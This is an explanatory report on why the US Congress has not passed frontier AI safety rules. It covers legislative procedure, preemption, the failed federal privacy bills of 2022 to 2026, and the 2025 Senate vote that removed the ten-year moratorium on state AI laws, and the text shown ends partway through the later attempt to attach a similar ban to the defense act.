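# Why the US Congress Has Not Passed Frontier AI Rules, and What the Delay Does to Regulatory Predictability

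## How Congress makes law, and which rules cover frontier AI today

Frontier models are the most capable AI models. Several US bills and laws define them as models trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations. The leading House bill on the subject, the FRONTIER Act, uses this threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun to train a frontier model. Rules for these companies can come from Congress, whose statutes bind the whole country, from any of the fifty states, or from the president, who directs the federal agencies.

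As of early December 2026, no federal statute sets safety duties for frontier developers, though California, New York and Illinois have frontier safety laws. Federal testing is voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, tests models by agreement with their developers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created the center, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* notes, and Congress has not yet written it into law. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Donald Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures such as safety audits, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The administration has also acted on its own authority, issuing an executive order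 against state AI laws in December 2025 and an export-control order on Anthropic's models in June 2026.

### From bill to statute

Only a member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill. The chamber then sends it to the committee that handles its subject, whose chair decides whether it goes any further. Committees receive far more bills than they can work through, according to *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. A chair who wants a bill to advance may hold a hearing, where agencies, companies and interest groups give their views. The decisive step is the markup, a meeting where committee members vote on amendments and then on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. The FRONTIER Act, whose lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan,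 a Massachusetts Democrat, went to two House committees on July 23, 2026, the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

In the House, the majority party's leaders then choose which bills reach the floor. Most of these bills are considered under suspension of the rules, which limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments, and requires a two-thirds vote to pass. For contested bills, the Rules Committee, where the majority party holds nine of thirteen seats, sets the terms of debate, and the bill then needs only a simple majority. A united majority party can therefore pass a bill without any votes from the other party.

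Under Senate rules, a simple majority cannot end debate on a bill, so opponents can filibuster, blocking a final vote indefinitely. The Senate can end a filibuster through cloture. Sixteen senators sign a motion, the Senate votes on it two session days later, and if 60 of the 100 senators agree, debate ends after at most 30 more hours. The bill then needs only a simple majority to pass. But the Senate usually also needs 60 votes to begin considering a contested bill, so supporters may have to win 60 votes twice. Senators often skip this procedure by unanimous consent, unless one of them objects.

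Both chambers must pass identical text. Usually the second chamber accepts the first chamber's version. Otherwise the two trade amendments or appoint a conference committee, a temporary group from both chambers, to write a compromise. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto and rarely gets it, so members tend to address the president's objections before passing a bill. They will have to do so from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers while Trump is still president.

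A bill that has not finished this process when the two-year Congress ends lapses, and its sponsors must start again. The current Congress, the 119th, ends on January 3, 2027.

### Where most bills stop

According to MundoNow's *US Congress on Track to Be Least Productive* (2026), members of the current Congress had introduced 16,823 bills and joint resolutions by October 2, 2026, and 120 of them, about 0.7 percent, had become law. Most bills fail, whatever their subject, so the failure of one AI bill does not by itself show that Congress has a special difficulty with AI.

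*Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate* (Volden and Wiseman 2024) traces what happened to House-passed bills in the three Congresses from 2017 to early 2023. In each Congress, the House sent the Senate more than 700 bills. Between 56 and 61 percent of them got no action there, not even a committee hearing. Another 28 percent became law as standalone bills in each Congress, and only 2 to 5 percent died on the Senate floor.

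The filibuster probably has more effect than those numbers suggest, because Volden and Wiseman count where bills stopped but not why. A majority leader who knows that a bill lacks 60 votes has little reason to spend days of floor time on it, and a committee chair has little reason to prepare it. Some of the bills that expired in committee probably did so because of the 60-vote threshold, but the data don't show how many.

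The current Congress had enacted 121 laws by mid-October, the second-lowest total at that stage in four decades, according to the Pew Research Center's *So Far, the 119th Congress Is Among the Least Productive* (DeSilver 2026). Only the previous Congress had enacted fewer, with 106. But that Congress ended with 274 laws, by MundoNow's figures, so about three-fifths of its output came in its last three months. An October total therefore doesn't reliably predict the final one, and counting laws treats a one-page law the same as a thousand-page package.

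### Discussion drafts, must-pass bills and reconciliation

Much of the work on AI legislation happens outside the sequence above. Sponsors often begin with a discussion draft, which is bill text they publish for comment before introducing a bill. It has no bill number, and they can change or abandon it without a vote. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*) and given CAISI a basis in statute (Rep. Trahan's office, *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*). The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft, as its sponsors acknowledge (Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

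A must-pass bill is one that Congress expects to enact every year, and the standard example is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets policy for the military. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) explains that fiscal year 2025 was the 64th in a row for which Congress enacted an NDAA, and that members often use it to carry measures unrelated to the armed services committees because they can count on it passing. The 2025 act ran to 794 pages. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that in late 2026 members of both parties wanted to add limits on AI chip exports to the next NDAA.

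Passing bills as part of larger packages has become more important. Volden and Wiseman searched the text of enacted laws for language from other bills. The share of House-passed bills that became law inside a larger package rose from 7 percent in the 2017–2018 Congress to 12 percent in the 2021–2022 one. Among Senate bills that had got past the committee stage, the number that became law this way rose from 36 to 102. A sponsor who attaches a measure to the defense bill does not have to win 60 votes for it separately. But the measure gets less open debate, and negotiators from the two chambers can drop it from the final text without a vote on it.

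Reconciliation is the only one of these routes that avoids the 60-vote threshold altogether. Congress adopts a budget resolution that instructs named committees to change spending, taxes or the debt limit by set amounts. The committees then write a bill to match. Senate debate on that bill stops after 20 hours, so a simple majority can pass it. Since 1980 Congress has considered 29 such bills and enacted 24, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026).

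The Byrd rule limits what a reconciliation bill can contain. Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia devised it in the 1980s to keep unrelated policy out of budget bills. Any senator can object to a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or whose budget effect is "merely incidental" to its other purposes. If the objection succeeds, the provision is removed and the rest of the bill proceeds. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025). A plain duty on AI developers to publish safety plans would almost certainly be removed, because it does not change federal spending or revenue. A condition on a federal grant has a better chance, because the rule allows for terms attached to federal spending. In 2025, the Senate removed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a reconciliation bill.

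### When federal and state rules meet

The Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) explains that courts decide how far preemption reaches in a given case by asking what Congress intended. Congress can state its intention in the statute or leave judges to infer it.

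Ceiling preemption bars states from adding their own duties on the same matter. Floor preemption displaces weaker state rules but leaves stricter ones in place. The Clean Water Act sets a floor, so states may adopt stricter water pollution standards than the federal one but not weaker ones, as ChangeLab Solutions points out.

Suppose a state requires AI developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, and Congress passes a law requiring reports within 30. If the federal law is a ceiling, the state's deadline is void and a developer has 30 days everywhere. If it is a floor, the 15-day rule survives because it is stricter. The developer then has 15 days in that state and 30 in the others, and the federal deadline would replace a state's 45-day rule. Without a federal law, the 15-day rule applies in the state that wrote it, and every other state may choose a different deadline or none.

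The outcome is harder to foresee if Congress sets the 30-day deadline and leaves out any clause on state law. A developer could obey both rules by reporting within 15 days, but a court could still strike down the state rule if it found that Congress meant 30 days to be a ceiling, or meant federal regulation to occupy the whole field. Adkins and colleagues show that the Supreme Court has been inconsistent in presuming that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers. Until a court ruled, neither the state nor the developer could be sure which deadline applied.

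Congress can also limit a preemption clause. A savings clause protects named kinds of state law, such as the right to sue for injuries, and a sunset clause ends a provision automatically (Duke University, 2022). The three-year term in the June draft worked as a sunset clause.

Supporters of broad preemption argue that one national rule spares companies conflicting duties and puts technical questions before expert federal agencies. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told a Washington panel in December 2026 that some state online-safety laws require age checks while restricting the personal data needed to make them (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Opponents answer that states can try out different policies and are closer to their voters. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, made that case on the same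 panel, though he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. The dispute is therefore partly about which subjects a federal law should cover, and a ceiling on a narrow subject may be easier to accept than one on AI as a whole. Agreement is hard to reach even on a narrow subject. Trahan now wants a floor in the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte has not endorsed the change.

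### What a president can do alone

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It is valid only if a statute or the Constitution gives the president authority for it, as Better Balance's *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017) explains. A president can order agencies to sue, write rules, or attach conditions to funding, so far as existing law allows, but cannot repeal a state law. Federal regulations can preempt state law just as statutes can, but an agency needs power from Congress to issue them.

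In a December 2025 order, Trump instructed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws, and he is right on that basic point of constitutional law. The order can still have effects, because a state may give up a law to keep its funding, or a judge may agree with the task force that an existing federal statute overrides a state law.

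Executive action is also easy to undo. The next president can revoke an order with another order, and a later commerce secretary could close CAISI because no statute protects it.

### Regulatory predictability

Regulatory predictability is how well a company or an agency can foresee what a rule will require, when it will start, who will enforce it, and how long it will last. A strict rule can be predictable, and a company with no obligations today may have no idea what it will have to do next year.

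All four questions came up at the December panel that Keith covered. Several proposals would require independent audits of AI developers, but Schruers said that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure and against which standards. Butler did not expect Congress to get a bill signed within a year, and Fiefia was not confident that it could pass a comprehensive law in that time. Butler also questioned whether existing federal agencies had the expertise to oversee AI. Fiefia objected to the three-year preemption term because states could not respond to new risks while it ran. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. The term also creates a difficulty for developers, since state duties could return when it expired.

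The 15-day reporting rule is clear on three of these questions and open on the fourth. A developer can read in the state's statute what it must report, from what date, and to whom. With no federal law in place, it cannot tell how long the rule will last, because Congress may pass a ceiling or a court may side with the Justice Department. It still has to build a reporting system that can meet the 15-day deadline.

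## Federal privacy bills that failed, 2022 to 2026

Congress has tried to regulate personal data for longer than it has tried to regulate frontier AI. Federal law protects some kinds of data, such as medical and school records, but no federal statute gives Americans general rights over the data businesses hold about them. House committee leaders have proposed a comprehensive privacy bill in each of the last three Congresses, but none has had a vote in the full House.

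Members of both parties say they want a national privacy standard. They disagree about whether it should override state privacy laws and whether it should include a private right of action, which would let people sue companies that break the law. Without that right, only government agencies could enforce it.

### The 2022 bill and California

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) had sponsors from both parties, including Frank Pallone, the New Jersey Democrat who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington, the committee's senior Republican. The bill would have limited companies to collecting the data they need to provide their products, let people correct or delete their data, and banned discriminatory uses of data and algorithms (Eggerton, *California Democrats Differ Over Comprehensive Federal Privacy Legislation*). On July 20,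 2022, the committee approved it 53 to 2 (Hendrix, 2022, *American Data Privacy and Protection Act Clears Committee*), making it the first comprehensive privacy bill to clear a House committee.

The bill would have given Republicans and businesses a federal law that displaced most state privacy laws, and in exchange Democrats would have gotten private lawsuits. Both sides accepted limits. The preemption clause spared many kinds of state law, including employee privacy laws (HR Policy Association, 2022). People would have had to wait two years after the act took effect before they could sue, which the committee had cut from four, according to Hunton's *House Committee Passes Comprehensive Federal Privacy Legislation* (2022). The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, welcomed a uniform standard but complained that the preemption clause still left states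 room to pass their own laws.

California had the opposite complaint. It had passed the first comprehensive state privacy law in 2018 and later set up an agency to enforce it. Both votes against the ADPPA in committee came from California Democrats, Anna Eshoo and Nanette Díaz Barragán. Eshoo proposed letting states pass stricter rules than the bill's, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals. The committee did not adopt the change, but it did give California's agency the power to enforce the federal act.

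That concession did not satisfy the state's leaders. On September 1, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, praised the committee's work but endorsed the concerns of California's governor and privacy agency about losing "the nation's strongest privacy rights", according to Orrick's *Pelosi cites preemption concerns in federal privacy bill* (2022). The Los Angeles Times' *Congress mulls data privacy bill that would void California's tougher protections* (2022) said her statement could doom the bill. Pelosi never scheduled a vote, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023.

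The committee margin suggests that the ADPPA could have passed the House, perhaps with the two-thirds needed under suspension of the rules. California's Democrats could block it without winning a vote because one of them, Speaker Nancy Pelosi, controlled the floor schedule. A privacy scholar defended Pelosi in *Nancy Pelosi Is Blocking Landmark Data Privacy Legislation*, arguing that the bill would have taken away California's existing protections and its freedom to strengthen them. But only five states had comprehensive privacy laws at the time, so holding the bill back protected Californians while leaving people in the other 45 states without the rights it would have given them.

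### The cancelled committee session of 2024

In April 2024 McMorris Rodgers, who now chaired the House committee, tried again with Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee. Their American Privacy Rights Act (APRA) would also have limited data collection to what a company needed, and given people rights to see, correct, delete and export their data and to opt out of targeted advertising. It would have displaced comprehensive state privacy laws, with a list of exceptions, and let individuals sue over many kinds of violation.

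The sponsors revised the text several times to win over Republicans. The June version dropped the civil rights section, along with provisions that would have made large companies assess their algorithms for harm and let people opt out of some automated decisions. Civil rights groups withdrew their support. House Republican leaders still objected, partly because of the private lawsuits. The committee cancelled its June 27 markup minutes before it was due to start.

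The APRA failed one step earlier than the ADPPA and had different opponents. Leaders of the majority party intervened both times. A Democratic speaker wanted to protect a state law, and Republican leaders wanted to protect businesses from lawsuits. A sponsor who compromised on either issue risked losing members who supported the rest of the bill.

Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution calls comprehensive privacy bills a springtime ritual of election years (Kerry 2026, *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round of federal privacy*). This timing did not help the bills pass, because a bill that appears in the spring has only a few months before campaigning begins.

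### The Republican bill of 2026

In February 2025 Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who had succeeded McMorris Rodgers as chair, set up a working group on privacy, according to Zweifel-Keegan and Botero's *SECURE Data Act* (2026). Its members were all Republicans. They received more than 250 written responses and met with over 170 organizations, by the count in the National Law Review's *One Nation, One Privacy Law* (2026). On April 21, 2026, John Joyce of Pennsylvania introduced the resulting bill, the *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act* (2026), or SECURE Data Act.

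The act would let people see, correct, delete and copy their data, and opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data and some automated decisions. Companies would need consent to process sensitive data, such as health diagnoses or precise location, and a parent's consent for anyone aged 13 to 15. The limit on collection is looser than in 2022, because a company could collect what is reasonably necessary for any purpose it has disclosed. A broadly written privacy notice would therefore permit broad collection.

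The bill would bar states from enforcing any rule that "relates to the provisions of this Act". The Supreme Court has read similar wording broadly in federal laws on airlines and employee benefits. Individuals could not sue under the bill, which would also repeal a 1988 statute that lets people sue companies for disclosing which videos they watched. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general would enforce the act. They would first have to give a company 45 days' notice, and a company that fixed the problem in that time would have committed no violation.

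The new bill thus dropped what Democrats had gained in the earlier bills and widened the preemption Republicans wanted. Pallone, who had sponsored the 2022 compromise, said it "protects corporations and their bottom line", according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP*. His opposition suggests that many Democrats are open to preemption but want stronger federal rights in return.

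At a subcommittee hearing on June 3, Guthrie argued that the United States was competing with China to innovate, not with Europe to regulate, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) lists 11 sponsors, all Republicans, and showed no formal action between the bill's referral to committee in April and the end of August. One sponsor, Obernolte, is a Californian, so the state's members do not vote as a bloc on preemption. The year-end priorities that Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) set out in October also omit comprehensive privacy. The bill will lapse on January 3 unless Congress takes it up in the next four weeks.

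### The case for and against private lawsuits

Supporters of private lawsuits argue that agencies are too small to police every company that handles personal data. The 45-day notice rule adds to this concern. If only an agency can act, and a company can escape liability by correcting its conduct after a warning, the company has little reason to comply before it is warned.

Opponents point to the California Invasion of Privacy Act, an old wiretapping law that allows damages of $5,000 per violation even when nobody was injured. Plaintiffs now use it against ordinary website features, including chatbots and tracking pixels. Mondaq's *Federal Government To The Rescue?* (2026) describes one frequent litigant who, according to a court brief, sent "hundreds or thousands" of demand letters to companies. A House bill introduced in September 2026 would bar such claims nationwide. California has narrowed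 the law so that, from January 2027, only its attorney general can bring some of the claims about website tracking, though Legal 500's *The Privacy Bills That Are Becoming Law In California* (2026) forecasts little change in the volume of lawsuits.

This history is a better argument against large fixed damages than against private lawsuits in general. Congress could let people sue only for harm they can prove. But most state legislatures have avoided the question by leaving enforcement to officials, and California's main privacy act lets consumers sue only over data breaches. These limits on lawsuits probably made the state laws easier to pass.

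### What the states did meanwhile

Twenty-three states now have comprehensive privacy laws, according to *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation* (Jones, 2026). Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont joined the list in 2026. *Adding to the Count* (National Law Review, 2026) lists 24, probably because it includes Florida, whose law applies to few companies.

The laws share a core. Mondaq's *The Privacy Patchwork Grows* explains that the four newest ones generally let people see, correct, delete and copy their data, and opt out of targeted advertising, data sales and certain profiling. They differ in whom they cover and in what counts as a sale:

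| State | Takes effect | Main size threshold | Does "sale" include non-cash exchanges? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | January 1, 2027 | $25 million in annual revenue, or data on 75,000 consumers, households or devices | Yes |
| Oklahoma | January 1, 2027 | Data on 100,000 consumers | No |
| Alabama | May 1, 2027 | Data on more than 25,000 consumers | In some cases |
| Vermont | January 1, 2028 | Data on 35,000 consumers | Yes |

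A company that trades customer data for advertising services may therefore be selling data under Louisiana's law but not under Oklahoma's. Jones reports CCIA's view that such differences raise costs and create uncertainty. In *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026), privacy law scholar Daniel Solove finds more similarities than differences among the state laws. Both views can be right, because a company can build one system for the shared rights and still have to track definitions state by state. States also keep changing their laws. In January 2027, Delaware will lower its threshold from 35,000 consumers to 10,000, according to Legal 500's *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again* (2026).

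### What the gap means for AI developers

AI developers train models on large amounts of text, much of it from the public web. The SECURE Data Act would not regulate most of that text, because it does not treat publicly available information as personal data. Most state privacy laws have a similar exclusion. The lack of a federal statute therefore matters less for web text than for data that users give to companies directly, such as chatbot conversations.

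The SECURE Data Act has a potentially large exception for that data. It would not restrict a company's use of personal data for "internal research to develop, improve, or repair a product, service, or technology". A developer could argue that training its next model on users' conversations is internal research. The bill does not settle this question, so the FTC or a court would have to decide.

Meanwhile, states are writing rules aimed at AI. Vermont's law includes disclosure requirements for large language models and counts inferences about a person as personal data. Delaware will require some companies to assess the impact of profiling used for significant automated decisions. Under the SECURE Data Act, people could opt out of an automated decision only if no human had any part in it and it denied them health care, rental housing or a job opportunity. A tenant would have no right to opt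 out if a large landlord's software recommended rejecting them and an employee approved the recommendation. The bill's preemption clause could also cancel Delaware's stricter rule.

A federal AI law might not settle these questions. The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft from June, would have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, but left general state privacy laws in place (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

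### What the privacy record predicts for AI safety bills

Broad agreement in principle is weak evidence that a bill will pass. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), both parties support bills that would require frontier developers to follow a risk framework. Both parties also supported most of the ADPPA, which did not pass.

The dispute over state law has already carried over to AI. If Trahan makes the FRONTIER Act a floor, she removes the objection that stopped the ADPPA, but she also takes away the uniform national rule that companies want most. The speaker's home state may matter again. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries of New York is set to become speaker in January. New York has its own frontier safety law to protect.

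Other features of the privacy fight may not carry over to frontier AI. Privacy laws cover thousands of ordinary businesses, while a frontier safety law would cover a handful of developers. Private lawsuits may also matter less, since a missing safety plan does not give millions of customers an obvious claim for damages. Narrower bills can do better. In June 2026, House members from both parties reached a deal on children's online safety that included changes to address Democratic concerns about privacy and state law, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026).

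The three privacy bills are little help in predicting how the Senate would treat an AI safety bill, because none of them got a vote there. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January, so even if every Democrat backed such a bill, it would need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster.

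## The ten-year ban on state AI laws that the Senate removed 99 to 1

The privacy bills would have put a federal law in place of the state laws they displaced. In 2025, without first agreeing on a federal AI law, Republicans in Congress twice tried to stop states from enforcing their own. They wrote the first ban into a budget reconciliation bill and hoped to put the second into the annual defense act. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, called the privacy disputes the nearest precedent and did not expect the disagreement over state law to fade.

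### The House text

The ban began in Brett Guthrie's House Energy and Commerce Committee, as part of the tax and spending package that Trump called his "big, beautiful bill". The committee approved it 29 to 24 on party lines on May 14, 2025, according to the National Law Review. Eight days later the full House passed the package 215 to 214.

Section 43201(c) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1* would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". The bill defined an automated decision system as any process based on machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics that issues a score, classification or recommendation to influence or replace a human decision. A formula that ranks job applicants would have qualified,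 even if nobody sold it as AI.

The ban would have covered existing and future state AI laws. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted at least 200 existing laws that the ban would have blocked, from bans on AI-generated deepfakes to rules for self-driving cars, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* put the number of state AI laws at nearly 100. Public Citizen's total is probably higher because it includes laws on automation generally. No state had a frontier safety law at the time. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted such laws, which the House text would have made unenforceable until 2035.

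The ban's exceptions were narrow. IAPP reported that a late change in the House exempted provisions that carry criminal penalties. To be exempt, any other law had to meet three conditions. Its main purpose and effect had to be making AI easier to deploy or adopt. It could not impose a substantive requirement on AI, unless the requirement came from federal law or from a general law that treated comparable products the same way. Any fee had to be reasonable and based on cost.

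A general state law against deceptive business practices treats chatbots like any other product, but its main purpose is not to help companies deploy AI, so it would have failed the first test. A state suing a chatbot company under such a law would have had to argue that a general law does not "regulate" AI at all. The free-market R Street Institute acknowledged in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* that the text left this unclear, and suggested that courts might read the ban narrowly because of the presumption against preemption. Companies and states would have learned the answer only through lawsuits.

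### Why the Senate turned the ban into a grant condition

Section 43201 would also have given the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. States would have received none of that money, so the ban on their laws had little to do with the spending. That left the ban open to challenge under the Senate's Byrd rule, which restricts provisions in budget reconciliation bills that don't mainly concern spending or revenue. Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* (2025) reported that prominent Republican senators knew of this risk. As a standalone bill, the ban would have needed 60 votes, and Republicans held 53 seats.

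On June 5 the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, released a version that made the ban a condition of new federal spending. The committee did this because the Byrd rule allows a provision that is a "necessary term or condition" of such spending. The text added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 to extend internet service to places that lack it. States could spend the new money on AI infrastructure, but only if they paused their AI laws for ten years.

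The change made the ban optional, because a state could decline the money and keep enforcing its AI laws. Split evenly among the fifty states, the $500 million would come to $10 million each. A condition on the whole BEAD program would have been much harder to refuse, because the program had $42.45 billion, about 85 times as much. Senators argued for the rest of June over whether the condition covered only the $500 million or the whole program.

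The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official who advises on the chamber's rules, cleared the provision on June 21, so it would not need 60 votes (Axios, 2025). Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposed the ban, then told Axios that the text allowed the administration to rescind existing BEAD grants and restart them only for states that agreed to the pause. Cruz said the condition covered only the new money. By June 26 the parliamentarian had reopened her review and wanted a rewrite, according to Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025). A day later she approved the provision again, as long as the conditions clearly applied only to the new $500 million.

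The last version of the text, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), did not end the dispute. It would have let the Commerce Department withdraw "grant funds awarded to an eligible entity" if a state had taken any of the new money and then broken the pause, and it did not separate old grants from new ones. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee, warned that states could lose their existing grants, and Cruz's office replied that she was "still wrong", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*. The wording gives some support to Cantwell's warning, though a state could have avoided the risk by refusing the new money. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the pause, concluded that the revisions had fixed nearly every problem of this kind but that one phrase might still cover the whole program.

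Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, identified another difficulty in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*. The text said that no participating state "may enforce" its AI laws, and courts have read similar wording in a federal airline law as allowing private companies to sue. An AI company could therefore have sued to block a state law, or used the pause as a defense when the state sued it. Arnold and Bullock argued that such a right cannot be a condition of a grant, because the company is not a party to the grant. They thought a short amendment could fix this by making loss of the new money the only penalty, but that amendment would also have prevented developers from using the pause in court.

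A condition on all the broadband money would have put real pressure on states, but it was open to challenge under the Byrd rule. A condition on only the new money was safe under the rule, but states could easily turn that money down. Tying the ban to broadband money also gave senators a new reason to object. Texas, Cruz's own state, had just adopted a broad AI law that would probably have put its share of the money at risk, according to The Texas Tribune (2025).

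### The opponents and the supporters

Democrats opposed the ban as a group, so the outcome depended on Republican critics. Republican dissenters in Congress were concerned about deepfakes, threats to jobs and the rights of state governments (The Markup, 2025). According to PBS, a majority of Republican governors signed a letter against the ban, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's first-term press secretary. State attorneys general from both parties also wrote to Congress. Parents whose children had died after online harms asked senators to remove the provision. One of them, Megan Garcia of Florida, said it would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity".

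Supporters mainly argued that a company selling the same software everywhere should not face fifty sets of rules. About 1,000 AI bills were pending or enacted in states and localities, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, argued that this patchwork would hold back American firms in their competition with China. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, said the federal government should set the rules for interstate commerce (Jackson 2025, *‘Big Beautiful’ Bill Blocking US State-Based AI Regulations Passes House*). Cruz's committee also collected endorsements from smaller firms and startups, which it called "Little Tech".

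The point about small firms is serious. Much of the cost of following a law is finding out what it requires, and a large company can spread that cost over far more revenue than a startup can. But the figure of 1,000 bills overstates the burden, because most bills fail and many AI laws, such as deepfake bans, require nothing from an ordinary software company. The difficulty of following fifty sets of rules is also a reason to adopt one national set, whereas the House text would have left companies with no AI-specific rules at all.

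In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, Cruz's side answered child-safety critics by saying that the revised text would not have affected a participating state's technology-neutral laws, including those on privacy, children's online safety and child sexual abuse material. This was a concession compared with the House text, but the exemption did not cover laws written specifically for AI, such as a state rule on chatbots for children.

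### The five-year compromise and the vote

Four Republican senators had publicly opposed the ban by late June: Ron Johnson (Wisconsin), Rand Paul (Kentucky), Josh Hawley (Missouri) and Marsha Blackburn (Tennessee). Together with the 47 members of the Democratic caucus, they made up 51 votes, enough to strike the provision. If Cruz won back one of them, the count would fall to 50, and an amendment fails on a tie.

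Cruz chose Blackburn. On Sunday, June 29, she announced a deal that cut the pause from ten years to five and let states keep enforcing some AI rules, including ones to protect children, as Communications Daily (2025) reported. Unlike the House version, the new text also said that a general law that imposed no special requirements on AI could qualify for an exception even if its purpose was not to promote AI.

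| | House bill | Senate committee text | Cruz–Blackburn amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| States covered | All | Those that take the new money | Those that take the new money |
| Link to federal money | None for states | $500 million, and perhaps all BEAD grants | $500 million, and perhaps all BEAD grants |
| Outcome | Passed the House, dropped by the Senate committee | Struck 99 to 1 | Withdrawn |

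The deal lasted about a day. Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, filed an amendment to remove the pause. Cantwell called the compromise a "brand-new shield against litigation and state regulation" and compared it to Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Church and labor groups, including the Writers Guild of America East, urged senators to reject it. On Monday night Blackburn abandoned the deal, telling MeriTalk in a statement that the language could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She added that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed federal ones on children's safety and online privacy.

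Blackburn then offered an amendment to strike the provision, joined by Cantwell, Markey and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). The Senate adopted it early on July 1, during a 27-hour session of votes on amendments. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025) lists the vote as 99 to 1. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against the amendment.

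The 99 to 1 margin overstates the opposition to the ban. Cruz himself voted to strike the provision, which he had promoted for a month. Once Blackburn had withdrawn her support and Collins had joined her, the opponents had at least 52 votes, and Republicans who favored the ban gained nothing by voting to keep it. They also had to protect the larger bill, which the Senate passed a few hours later by 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. One more Republican vote against the bill would have defeated it, so its leaders had little room to insist on a provision that divided the party. The House accepted the Senate's text on July 3, and Trump signed it the next day.

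Better drafting would probably not have saved the pause, although the Center for American Progress (2025) blamed its defeat on drafting flaws and on the effort to fit it into the reconciliation rules. The broadband link did cost Cruz support, but the parliamentarian had cleared the provision twice, and the governors and Blackburn objected to blocking state laws at all. Because the filibuster did not apply, the pause needed only a simple majority, which Republicans could not reach with their own 53 seats.

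### The second attempt, in the defense act

Supporters tried again that fall. House Republican leaders were considering adding a ban on state AI laws to the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, according to November 17 reports that the Center for American Progress cited. Trump backed the idea, and the White House pressed Congress hard to include it, according to PYMNTS's *State AI Moratorium Dropped From Defense Authorization Bill* (2025). Large technology companies also lobbied for it.

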